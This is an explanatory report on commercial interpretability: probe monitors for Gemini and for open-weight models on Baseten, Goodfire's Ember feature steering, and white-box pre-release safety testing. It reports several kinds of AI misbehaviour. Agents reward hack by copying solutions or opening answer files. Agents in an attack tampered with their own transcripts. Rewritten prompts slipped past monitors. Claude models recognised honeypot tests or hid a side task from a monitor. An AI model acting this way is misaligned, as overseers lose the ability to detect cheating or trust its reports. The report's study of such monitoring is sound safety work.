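The saving in computation is also hard to estimate precisely. If the 8% of prompts passed to Flash are of average length, the cascade needs about a twelfth of the computation that Flash would need to check everything. Kramár and colleagues put the figure at about a fiftieth for a cascade that still outperforms Flash, and they report in an appendix that the best setting passes on about 3% of prompts, not 8%. The saving is large on any of these figures, but a company should measure it on its own traffic, especially if the uncertain prompts tend to be long.

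Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, so the most capable model may not be the best judge.

### AlphaEvolve's search for better probes

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and builds on the ones that score best. They gave it code for a standard attention probe, and it tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the search, it produced a version of MultiMax without being given one. The final design uses the highest and lowest values of each of its internal measurements across the prompt.

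That design reduced the test error from the standard attention probe's 3.53% to 2.53%, about the same as the designs people had produced. The probes trained only on short prompts, but AlphaEvolve's search scored the designs partly on long ones, so its success doesn't show that it would have solved the problem without long examples.

Automated search also produces results that score well only because of flaws in the scoring. Some designs scored well because of a lucky training run, so the team had to train each one several times. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve attacks instead, AlphaEvolve found very long prompts that crashed the server. The scoring counted a missing response as a success, so the team had to change it. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with small searches and tracking measures that the search does not optimize.

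Companies with short, predictable prompts may not need any of the new designs. On 12 public datasets where the training and test examples were alike, the standard attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's.

### Attackers who adapt

Each test set so far contains attacks written with little regard for the detector. Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite short attacks as stories containing the same request. To check that a rewritten prompt was still dangerous, they had a model compare Gemini's answer to it with the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request. They counted a rewrite only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful.

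The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten prompts, while prompted Flash missed 21%. Replacing the rolling windows with MultiMax at test time reduced the probe's miss rate to 23%, but raised its false alarm rate on short hard negatives from 6.7% to 12.8%.

The attacker did not need to learn from its failures. In early tests, ten rounds in which it saw whether each attempt had worked did no better than ten separate first attempts. After AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions, a single attempt both got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer 26% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of:

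1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 95%

The real figure is probably lower, because some requests are harder to disguise than others. Even so, a system that only blocks individual prompts gives a persistent user many chances. An operator could count flags per account and investigate users who trigger several.

The selected probe is also weak at detecting conversations that gradually turn malicious. It missed 26% of them, while Flash missed 14%. The training data contained only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help.

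### Evidence of live use

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed live probes in Gemini, and they thank Google's Gemini Introspection workstream for adding probes to production systems. This is good evidence that some probes went live, but it doesn't establish that the selected probe is one of them. They do not name the Gemini products involved, explain what happens after a probe flags a prompt or give any results from live traffic.

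Google's later documents add little about the probes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports that the model had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level above it. The card says the company continued to use safeguards against cyber misuse but does not mention probes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, refers readers to the February card for its safeguards.

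Google DeepMind's July card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), reports that the company strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons misuse to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. It doesn't explain what changed, so the improvement could come from better probes, other classifiers or further training of the model. The card also reports that unjustified refusals rose by 0.25 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash. That figure comes from an automated test of borderline prompts, so it doesn't show how often a cyber probe interrupts real users.

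## Selling probe monitors for open-weight models

Anthropic and Google can attach probes to Claude and Gemini because they run those models themselves. A company that rents a closed model through an API gets only text back, so it can't probe the model directly. It can probe a separate sidecar model, as Rakuten does, but the sidecar's activations reflect how the sidecar processes the conversation, not what the main model computed while writing its replies. This difference matters little for finding phone numbers, but it matters more for detecting whether a coding agent is knowingly cheating.

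Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its activations, but the largest ones are hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so many companies rent the model from a host. Mint's *The $13 Billion AI Startup Betting on Cheaper Alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic* describes Baseten, one such host, as a layer of software on top of computing capacity from 20 cloud providers.

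Customers who use K3 through an ordinary API also get only text, but the host has the activations and can run a probe for them without the model developer's help. According to press reports, Goodfire launched probe monitors on Baseten in October 2026. Goodfire had previously offered a steering service, and in February it listed "inference-time monitors" among the uses of its platform.

### What the serving software must expose

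An inference server, the program that runs a model, normally discards a layer's activations once later layers have used them. To run a probe, the host has to change the server to read them first. Goodfire did this to study Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. According to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, its engineers made their own version of an inference server and kept their changes small. They could then apply interpretability methods to the model in a single overnight run. A live monitor, by contrast, has to read activations on every request without slowing the replies.

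It makes sense to run the probe inside the server and send out only its scores. For a million-token prompt, the longest K3 accepts, one layer's activations can take up several gigabytes, while a four-byte score for each token would total 4 megabytes.

Several techniques that make serving faster can interfere with a probe. The most awkward is prefix caching, where the server saves its work on text it expects to see again, such as an agent's instructions and earlier steps. When that text recurs, the server skips those tokens, so the probe has no new activations to read. The host can save the old scores along with the cached text, or give up some speed and process the tokens again. Baseten sends requests for one DeepSeek model to machines that already hold the relevant context, according to Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses the company's blog posts.

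Plushcap also lists three other techniques that Baseten discusses:

- In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses. The monitor has to discard the scores of rejected tokens.
- Some hosts process the prompt on one machine and write the reply on another. A running average then has to move between machines with the request.
- Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which slightly changes the activations. The developer should test the probe on the compressed model that customers actually use.

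### Refitting the probe when the model changes

Hosts of open-weight models replace them often. On 13 September, Baseten's *Changelog* (2026) announced that six models, including Kimi K2.6, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, would go out of service on 25 September. A customer with a probe on one of them would have had twelve days to move to another model, fit a new probe and test it.

On 23 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of K3 with further training. If the new model's layers are the same size as K3's, a K3 probe will run on it without an error message, but its scores may no longer mean the same thing.

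Refitting a linear probe and choosing a new threshold take little computation, but the labels are harder to replace if the probe is meant to detect the model's own misconduct. K3.1 Pro's activations when it reads a transcript of K3 cheating may differ from its activations when it cheats. A careful developer would therefore collect and label new runs for each model, which is likely to cost more than the fitting.

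The problem is worse during training, when the weights keep changing. Baseten's system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes about 36 seconds on average to put new weights into use, according to Plushcap. During such a run, the model soon differs from the one the probe was fitted to, so the developer has to keep checking the probe against new labels.

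### Two sets of figures for the Baseten monitors

Goodfire tested its monitors on K3, and press reports give two sets of figures. The higher price in each set is presumably for a language model that reads everything.

| | Figures for 1,500 sessions | Figures per million exchanges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 94% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 8.7% | 5.5% |
| Cost with the monitor | $51 | About $185 |
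| Cost of the alternative | $233 | $200,000 |
| Monitor, per session or exchange | $0.034 | $0.000185 |
| Alternative, per session or exchange | $0.155 | $0.20 |
| Saving | 4.6-fold | About 1,080-fold |

The detection rates are almost the same, but the savings differ by a factor of more than 200. The difference between a session and an exchange doesn't easily explain this, because the alternative costs about the same per session as per exchange, while the monitor costs 184 times as much per session.

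The $185 can't include a second check at the alternative's price of $0.20 per exchange. At a false positive rate of 5.5%, at least 55,000 of every million harmless exchanges would need checking, which would cost at least $11,000. The $185 therefore seems to cover the probe alone, or a probe with a far cheaper second check.

The $51 could include a second check. It would pay for the alternative to read about 328 of the 1,500 sessions. If 230 of the sessions were bad, a probe with the reported rates would flag about 327:

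0.94 × 230 + 0.087 × 1,270 ≈ 327

This fits well, but it is only an inference. The $51 could instead include the cost of rerunning recorded sessions through K3 to get the activations. A buyer should ask Goodfire which costs each price covers and whether the error rates describe the probe or the whole system.

### What happens to a million sessions

Suppose a host screens a million sessions, of which 1,000 are bad, and the monitor has a detection rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 5.5%. It catches 930 bad sessions and misses 70. It also flags 5.5% of the 999,000 harmless ones:

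0.055 × 999,000 ≈ 54,900

Only about one flag in 60 is correct. At two minutes per flag, one employee would need more than 1,800 hours, about a year of work, to review them all. With the other pair of rates, 94% and 8.7%, the monitor would catch ten more bad sessions but raise about 32,000 more false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the rates apply to whole sessions. If the monitor instead had a 5.5% chance of wrongly flagging each exchange, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 68% of harmless sessions with 20 exchanges:

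1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

A second stage has to clear nearly all the false alarms without clearing many of the real cases. Suppose it keeps 90% of the bad sessions that the probe flagged:

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 930 | 54,945 |
| Still flagged if the second stage clears 98.5% of false alarms | 837 | 824 |
| Still flagged if it clears 99.83% of false alarms | 837 | 93 |

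The second stage has to dismiss 98.5% of the false alarms for half of the remaining flags to be correct, and 99.83% for nine in ten to be correct. These targets are hard to meet because the probe has already flagged every harmless session that reaches the second stage as suspicious. The operator should test the second stage on flagged sessions, since a low error rate on ordinary traffic does not show that it can meet these targets.

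The second stage also reduces the saving. If it costs $0.20 per session, checking the 55,875 flagged sessions costs about $11,200. The system is then about 18 times cheaper than reading every session with a language model, rather than 1,080 times.

The open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written policy, is one candidate for the second stage. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends it where explainable labels matter more than speed. Speed matters less in the second stage because it reads only a small part of the traffic. A human reviewer can also check the model's written reasoning, whereas a linear probe outputs only a score.

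The host decides separately how to respond to a flag. It can record the session, stop the reply or wait for the second check. It can't take back text that the user has already seen, but it can hold an agent's next command until the check is complete. Baseten is testing a platform called Carbon that could help with this. Carbon runs agents in isolated environments, can restore them from saved copies, and works with NVIDIA software that quarantines agents that look unsafe, according to Plushcap. This is a general safety feature, and it doesn't show what happens when Goodfire's monitors raise a flag.

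### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent might find the answer key or write a program that works only on the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect it.

Goodfire first measured how often three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, engaged in reward hacking on three common agent benchmarks, and found it in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently. They also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model can do while still solving the problem honestly. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often these models do something as serious as breaking into a server.

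To find an internal sign of reward hacking, Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples and a difference in means, which can also produce a steering vector. A token scores high if its activations resemble those in the examples of reward hacking.

Goodfire then looked at which passages of internet text scored highest. One described computers designed to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast. Another described a system that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Neither looks much like the synthetic code, which suggests that the signal isn't specific to that code.

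However, both passages are about cheating, so the signal may respond to the topic of cheating as well as the act. An agent might trigger it by considering and then rejecting a shortcut, or by fixing a loophole in a grading program at a user's request. McKenzie and colleagues' probe made a similar mistake with the word "emergency".

Goodfire mainly compared its probes with chain-of-thought monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning an agent writes as it works. It reports that the probes caught hacks the monitors missed and generalized well beyond their training data. Some models have reason to leave things out of what they write. Goodfire says that in July, models involved in an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

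Hacks that a text monitor misses are difficult to count because the transcript may not reveal them. One solution is a honeypot, a planted opportunity to cheat. If the agent takes it, researchers know that it cheated, whatever it wrote. *Breaking Bad* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, cites Goodfire's work as an example of this approach. It also cites the finding that probes catch hacks that text monitors miss, but this citation is not an independent replication.

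Even a fairly weak probe could catch some cases that a text monitor misses, as long as the two make different mistakes. A more useful test would measure how many more hacks the two catch together than the text monitor catches alone, at the same false positive rate. It should also include honest runs in which the agent discusses cheating.

If probes do catch hacks that leave no trace in the text, a text-only second stage would tend to clear the cases that make the probe worth buying. For a coding agent, a better second check might examine which files the agent opened or run its solution on new tests.

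*Breaking Bad* describes probes meant to give an earlier warning. They respond to an internal state in which a task is going badly, and the researchers built them without examples of hacking. The researchers then steered models with this state to test whether it causes hacks. A warning before a hack could give an operator time to step in, but these probes might also raise more false alarms, because many tasks go badly without the agent cheating.

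### Monitoring a model during training

Reward-hacking probes may be more useful to companies that train models than to those that screen customers. If half of all runs involved hacking, a monitor with the 93% and 5.5% rates from the Baseten figures would be right in about 94% of its flags:

0.93 × 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.5 + 0.055 × 0.5) ≈ 94%

When one session in a thousand was bad, less than 2% of the same monitor's flags were right. The reward-hacking probes may have different error rates, but their flags would also be right more often when the behavior they target is common. A false alarm also does less damage in training, where it might waste one run but doesn't interrupt a customer. Goodfire suggests using flags to pause a hack in progress, or to find and repair tasks that are impossible or easy to cheat on.

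*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets out a stricter way to test such monitors. Models train in environments with a known loophole while either a probe or a prompted judge monitors them for hacking. The probe uses the MultiMax design from the Gemini work. It is trained on other environments, and its threshold is set to give a 5% false positive rate on validation data. The judge is given a description of the environment but not of the loophole.

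The researchers compare both against monitors with perfect labels and monitors whose labels they randomly corrupt to 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. They also train one model with no monitor and another with the loophole removed. These controls help separate the effect of the monitor from that of ordinary training. A real monitor's mistakes may be more harmful than random ones, because a model can learn to exploit a kind of hack that the monitor consistently misses.

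Goodfire has also used probes to set the reward in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports on work the company released on 5 November. In one experiment, researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time. Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces cheating, but it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. A model 1/300 the size of K3 would have about 9 billion parameters.

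Training against a probe also makes the probe less useful as a monitor. The model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat in a way the probe does not detect, and either would lower the score. A developer who trains against a probe needs a separate test, such as new honeypots, to find out which happened.

### Competitors and customers

The monitors' closest competitors may be small text classifiers, some of which Baseten also hosts. In October, Baseten added elephant-1 and mammoth-1, which can classify text and score it against written criteria. It then added joey-1, an open-weight classifier with 2 billion parameters. All three work without access to activations.

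Small classifiers could also be cheap. A model with 2 billion parameters needs about 4 billion operations per token, not counting the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. If an exchange is 20,000 tokens long and a $3-an-hour chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, processing the exchange takes 0.2 seconds and costs about $0.00017, or $170 per million exchanges. That is close to the $185 reported for Goodfire's monitor. The classifier might be less accurate, and real prices include more than chip time, but a buyer should compare the monitor with a small classifier as well as with the $200,000 alternative.

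Other hosts have the same access to activations, so they could offer probes too. Fireworks AI, which competes with Baseten, has already read activations from Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B using a method called the Jacobian Lens. The method uses a layer's activations to show which words the model is likely to write before it writes them. This work is a research demonstration, not a monitoring service.

There is less evidence about who uses Goodfire's monitors. Mint names Cursor, Mercor and OpenEvidence as Baseten customers, but they could be paying only for hosting. Baseten's changelog entries from 11 September to 30 October cover new models, web search and changes to access keys, and do not mention the monitors. The launch reports support rating the monitors as a product on offer on the four-level scale. Evidence of live use would require a customer's account of which traffic the monitors check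 and what happens after a flag.

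## Selling feature steering to developers

The monitors on Baseten read a model's activations without changing them. An earlier Goodfire product, Ember, also let developers change the activations to adjust a hosted model's behaviour without training it.

The best-known example of this kind of steering is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic made in 2024 by strongly amplifying a feature in Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Strad, who summarised a Goodfire demonstration for the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the model brought up the bridge in every response, whatever the user had asked. The edit clearly worked, but these irrelevant mentions would be a problem in a commercial product such as a customer service assistant.

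### What Ember offered

Goodfire began with a research preview, a desktop interface for steering Llama 3 8B, which it announced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. On 23 December 2024 it launched Ember with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire ran the models on its own servers and computed their SAE features. Developers could search the features by meaning, see which ones were active in a conversation, and raise or lower them through an API.

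Contrary Research, which profiled Goodfire for investors in August 2025, lists prices of $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one. Each organisation could process up to 50,000 tokens a minute:

50,000 × 60 × 24 = 72 million tokens a day

On the larger model, a customer who used the full allowance around the clock would have paid about $137 a day, or $50,000 a year. If an exchange took 1,000 tokens, the allowance would have covered 50 exchanges a minute, which is enough for a prototype or a small service but not for a large consumer product, unless Goodfire raised the limit for bigger customers.

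### From a feature search to a saved model

The example in Goodfire's *Quickstart* is a chatbot that tells jokes when it talks like a pirate. The developer starts by creating a "variant" of Llama 3.3 70B, which at first behaves exactly like the original.

Next, the developer searches for features to edit. A text search for "funny" returns features whose labels have a similar meaning, and another search finds features that are active when the model talks like a pirate. If the right label is hard to guess, the developer can use contrastive search, which takes two sets of example chats, one with the wanted behaviour and one without it, and finds the features that distinguish them. According to Contrary Research, it then re-ranks these features by how well they fit a description of the behaviour.

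The developer then sets a rule that raises two joke features to 0.5 whenever the pirate features are active. A second rule stops the reply if the pirate features rise above 0.75 and returns an error that the developer's program can handle. To check the result, the developer can list the features most active in a conversation or at a single token, such as the punchline.

Finally, the developer saves the variant as a small text file that contains the edits and rules but none of the model's weights. The developer's program sends these edits with each request, and Goodfire's server applies them to the original model. Each file refers to the features of one SAE on one model, so it is meaningless for any other model.

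With Auto Steer, the developer types a short request, such as "be funny", and the tool finds relevant features, chooses a strength for each and returns a list of edits to apply. A similar tool writes the conditions that trigger a rule. Given the word "pirates", it selects five features and sets how active they must be. Goodfire allowed only 30 of these automatic requests a minute, compared with 1,000 ordinary searches, which suggests that they took far more computation.

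### The company's case for steering

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published a month before Ember, argues that developers who keep adjusting a prompt soon stop making progress, and that each fix tends to break something else. Fine-tuning needs expertise, time and a carefully chosen dataset, and the model may learn accidental patterns from the data. A feature edit needs no training data, and a developer can test it as quickly as a new prompt. Goodfire presented steering as an addition to prompting and still recommended fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts.

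Goodfire based its list of uses on work with customers, whom it did not name:

- A developer can make answers more or less concise by degrees, where a prompt tends to be all or nothing.
- A company with ten customer segments can adjust a few features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts.
- Users can set their own preferences with sliders.
- A customer service agent can offer a bigger discount when the model detects that the customer is angry.

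Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Goodfire's evidence for the first advantage was a chart of average answer length at different steering strengths, which can't show whether the shorter answers were still complete. A prompt can also ask for 50 words or 200. As for the second advantage, a program can use one shared prompt and insert a different sentence for each segment.

Goodfire also observed that its customers preferred prompting to fine-tuning partly because they wanted to move quickly to newer models. The same concern counts against steering, because a prompt usually works, at least roughly, on a newer model, while developers can't use a feature edit until someone trains an SAE for that model and labels its features.

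At launch, Goodfire was most enthusiastic about using steering to prevent jailbreaks. When a rule detects features typical of a jailbreak, it turns up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire reported a large gain in robustness on prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of jailbreak tests, with no effect on performance, speed or cost. But the rule will also push the model towards refusing any harmless message that activates the jailbreak features, and a test made up of attacks can't measure how often that happens.

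The case for steering is stronger with images, because positions and gradual changes are hard to specify in words. In May 2025, Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced Paint With Ember, which edits the activations of the image model SDXL-Turbo. It divides the model's internal picture into a 16-by-16 grid and offers 10,240 features to paint with. A user can paint a lion's face in one corner, and Strad describes how turning down the mane makes the face look more like a tiger's. But Paint With Ember was a public demonstration, and it doesn't show that designers would pay for the tool.

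### Who used Ember to steer

Goodfire named three early users at launch: Rakuten; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. It also listed three uses, without matching them to the users. Only one clearly involves steering, which is improving scores on safety benchmarks by activating features. The other two are finding new scientific knowledge in specialised models and studying how a model represents personal data.

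Other documents help to fill in the matches:

| User | Documented use | Did it steer a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Haize Labs | Raised and lowered features to provoke unwanted behaviour | Yes, to test models |
| Rakuten | Detected personal data | No, the features served as a detector's inputs |
| Apollo Research | Named as a user, with no specific use | Unknown |
| Arc Institute | Looked for biological concepts in a DNA model | No, the work was research |
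| Hackathon participants, November 2024 | Built prototypes that detect attacks or suppress hazardous behaviour | Some did, in experiments |

The Haize Labs work is the clearest case of a named user steering a model. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* presents it as a way to find vulnerabilities, so Haize Labs was testing the steered model, not offering it to the public as a product. Side effects that would annoy a customer matter much less in testing, because the tester wants the model to misbehave.

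Many of Ember's own examples don't steer either. In one, a program switches to a longer prompt when a feature shows that the user wants code. In another, the model stops when a Coca-Cola feature activates, and the program fetches information about the brand before the model continues. A third sorts tweets by sarcasm. Goodfire also used three features to build a financial news classifier, which reached 75% accuracy. All of these examples read features to make a decision, which a probe could also do.

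Contrary Research describes one example that does use steering, by setting features for celebrities to negative values. The model then describes Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and leaves out his career. Contrary Research calls this knowledge removal, but the facts return when the edit is turned off.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, appeared a month after Ember's launch and tested a dozen methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used each method to work 500 concepts, one at a time, into the models' answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt to elicit the concept. The trained methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, which a language model also helped write.

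A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for a pancake recipe. A fluent recipe that mentions the bridge but skips half the steps might score 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A fluent essay about the bridge with no recipe scores 2, 0 and 2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. Golden Gate Claude at full strength would often fail this way.

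These are the average scores over the two layers tested in each model:

| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Win rate against SAE steering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Learns an edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one vector that both detects and steers | 0.57 | 0.52 | 81.8% |
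| Difference in means | Adds the gap between two averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | Adds the feature's vector | 0.16 | 0.17 | – |

Prompting scored about four times as high as SAE steering on the smaller model and over six times as high on the larger one. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting, but SAE steering hardly improved with size. If this trend continues, the gap would be wider on Ember's 70-billion-parameter Llama, although Wu and colleagues did not test a model that large.

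For every steering method tested, a stronger edit made the model worse at following the instruction. Earlier studies, including one by Anthropic, had found the same trade-off.

In a test relevant to contrastive search, Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature that best separated examples with a concept from examples without it. Steering with these features scored 0.157 on average, slightly below the 0.165 for features chosen by their labels. A feature that is good at detecting a concept may therefore be poor at producing it.

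AxBench is only indirect evidence about Ember, because it used Google's SAEs, steered with one feature at a time, and relied on many features whose labels describe particular words rather than broad ideas. Ember's customers were more likely to want a tone or style than a mention of a specific object, and Auto Steer could combine several features. Goodfire also recommended adding steering to a good prompt, while AxBench compared the two as alternatives. Still, a developer with limited time would do better to improve the prompt than to work on steering, unless a test on the task at hand shows otherwise.

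### Better features and the damage that remains

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in 2026 that AxBench had underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They then removed features that had little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches from the rest, and tested 20 steering strengths for each.

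With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Part of the improvement came from choosing better features, since the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels. Steering strength probably explains less of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for each concept.

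The steered model nearly matched the prompted one on the concept score. Prompting won overall, so most of the gap must come from the other two scores, which measure instruction following and fluency. Steering put the right subject into the answer but made the answer worse. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

The improvement may not carry over to a developer with a specific request. Jørgensen and Hansen searched thousands of features for ones that matched some tag well, while a developer starts with a behaviour and needs a feature for it, and such a feature may not exist. The ratings are also imperfect, because the judging model sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that was plainly on the subject. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher ratings than the model, but there was no clear bias towards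 either method.

Goodfire has continued to work on steering. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes using the geometric shapes in which models store related concepts to steer the models better. In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued that SAEs may often be unnecessary, because most individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, already have one main job. His preliminary estimate for the open model Qwen3-32B was about 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Some people compared the work to the most famous papers in AI, while some interpretability researchers were unimpressed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi judges it important but oversold. If the estimate holds up, developers could edit neurons without training an SAE first, though it doesn't show that those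 edits would do less damage.

### The end of the API

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to several older posts, including its post arguing for steering and *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Goodfire wrote in the notice that its SAE demo interface and API "have been deprecated", but gave no reason.

Software companies call a product "deprecated" when they have withdrawn it or no longer recommend it, so the notice doesn't establish when the service stopped. API Evangelist, an independent directory, still listed the Ember API in its profile *Goodfire* in October 2026. But it compiles its profiles from public documents, so a listing doesn't mean that the API still answers requests.

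Several explanations fit the timing. The Llama models were more than a year old, and each replacement would have needed a new SAE. Goodfire had often found that raw activations worked better than SAE features for detection. In February, it announced its Series B funding and a "model design environment", a platform for companies that build models. Demand may also have been weak, although Contrary Research had reported in August 2025 that Ember's traffic was nearly tripling every month. It attributed that growth to hundreds of researchers, who may not have been a profitable market.

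Developers who had built on Ember could not move their saved variants directly to another host, because other hosts do not offer Goodfire's features. However, Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had made the SAEs public in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia, an online library of SAE features, still listed the larger one in 2026. A company could therefore run Llama itself and rebuild its edits, but it would have to write and maintain the steering software. Anyone who buys steering as a service should check in advance whether the SAE is available for download.

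### Silico and the life sciences

Goodfire's next product, Silico, began as an internal tool. *Build AI models the way you write software*, published by Goodfire, describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Silico can look for the causes of a wrong prediction, check a model for signs of poor training, and help developers change the training data or objective. The analyst firm Verdantix reports that individual researchers can download it for macOS and that companies can run an enterprise version on their own infrastructure.

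Silico's enterprise price is $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can reach seven figures, and a $1 million project costs about as much as 83 seats for a year. Ember's per-token pricing suited developers who wanted to run a changed model, while Silico charges for each person who studies or improves one. Its natural customers are companies that train models. There are fewer of them than companies that rent models, but they have larger budgets and full access to the weights.

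Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* cites results from the company's own projects. In one, a type of intervention cost about 90 times less than a prompted judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. In another, an image-style generator for materials produced about 30% more viable candidates after Goodfire gave it feedback from its own activations. These figures come from the vendor, and a candidate that appears viable on a computer is still several steps from being a useful material.

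Much of Goodfire's work with partners is in science. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 26 of the model and found features for known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between the gene segments a cell keeps and the ones it cuts out. Contrary Research reports that most of the features had high F1 scores when Goodfire compared them with existing genome annotations.

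That comparison shows that the features can recover what biologists already know. There is less evidence that they can reveal anything new. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Arc's co-founder, Patrick Hsu, as saying the tools had helped to "extract novel biological concepts", but he said this in a funding announcement and did not name any of the concepts.

A developer who wants a chatbot to be funny can ask it to be, and AxBench shows that prompting is hard to beat. Interpretability has a clear advantage with DNA models because nobody can ask them in plain English what they have learned about genes, so there is no alternative to reading their activations that is as easy as prompting.

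In 2025, Goodfire announced two more scientific partnerships, one in July with Radical AI, which develops new materials, and one in September on genomic medicine. Both are about using interpretability for scientific discovery, not selling steered models.

### Other companies that sell steering

Contrary Research's August 2025 profile describes three smaller companies with related products. One of them, Tilde, had raised $8 million. It released Sieve, the method for keeping regular expressions out of Benchify's code, a week before Ember's launch, and has since turned to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train.

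Wisent, founded in 2025, is the closest to a direct competitor. Its API lets developers change a model's activations using filters made by contrasting small sets of examples, so it doesn't need to train an SAE for every new model. The AxBench method most similar to Wisent's, difference in means, beat SAE steering but scored only 0.24, far below prompting. Wisent had raised at most £500,000, so it was at a very early stage.

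Reticular edits features in protein models. It has shown it can control how much of a predicted protein is exposed to the surrounding liquid without changing the input sequence. Like Evo 2, these models can't be prompted in plain English.

Contrary Research does not name any customer that uses steering from any of these companies in a live service, and Goodfire does not name one for Ember in its launch posts. Benchify's trial of Sieve also did not reach production.

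## Using interpretability in reviews before a model is released

Anthropic steers new Claude models in its own safety tests before releasing them, to find out whether they behave well only because they recognise that they are being tested.

A developer might test a model by giving it a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model refuses, it might refuse in real use too, or it might have noticed that the situation was artificial, which would make the refusal much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Both explanations fit the same transcript, so the developer has to look for a difference in the model's activations. Anthropic calls such checks "white-box", in contrast to "black-box" tests, which measure only behaviour.

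### Why transcripts may not be enough

In September 2025, Anthropic reported testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The model never misbehaved, but it wrote that the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time. Models rarely do anything harmful after writing this, so the perfect score was hard to interpret.

The simplest remedy is to discard every transcript that mentions a test, but that would have left fewer than 20 of the 100. This remedy also works only if the model always writes down its suspicions, and written reasoning may have become less revealing. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, the model mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

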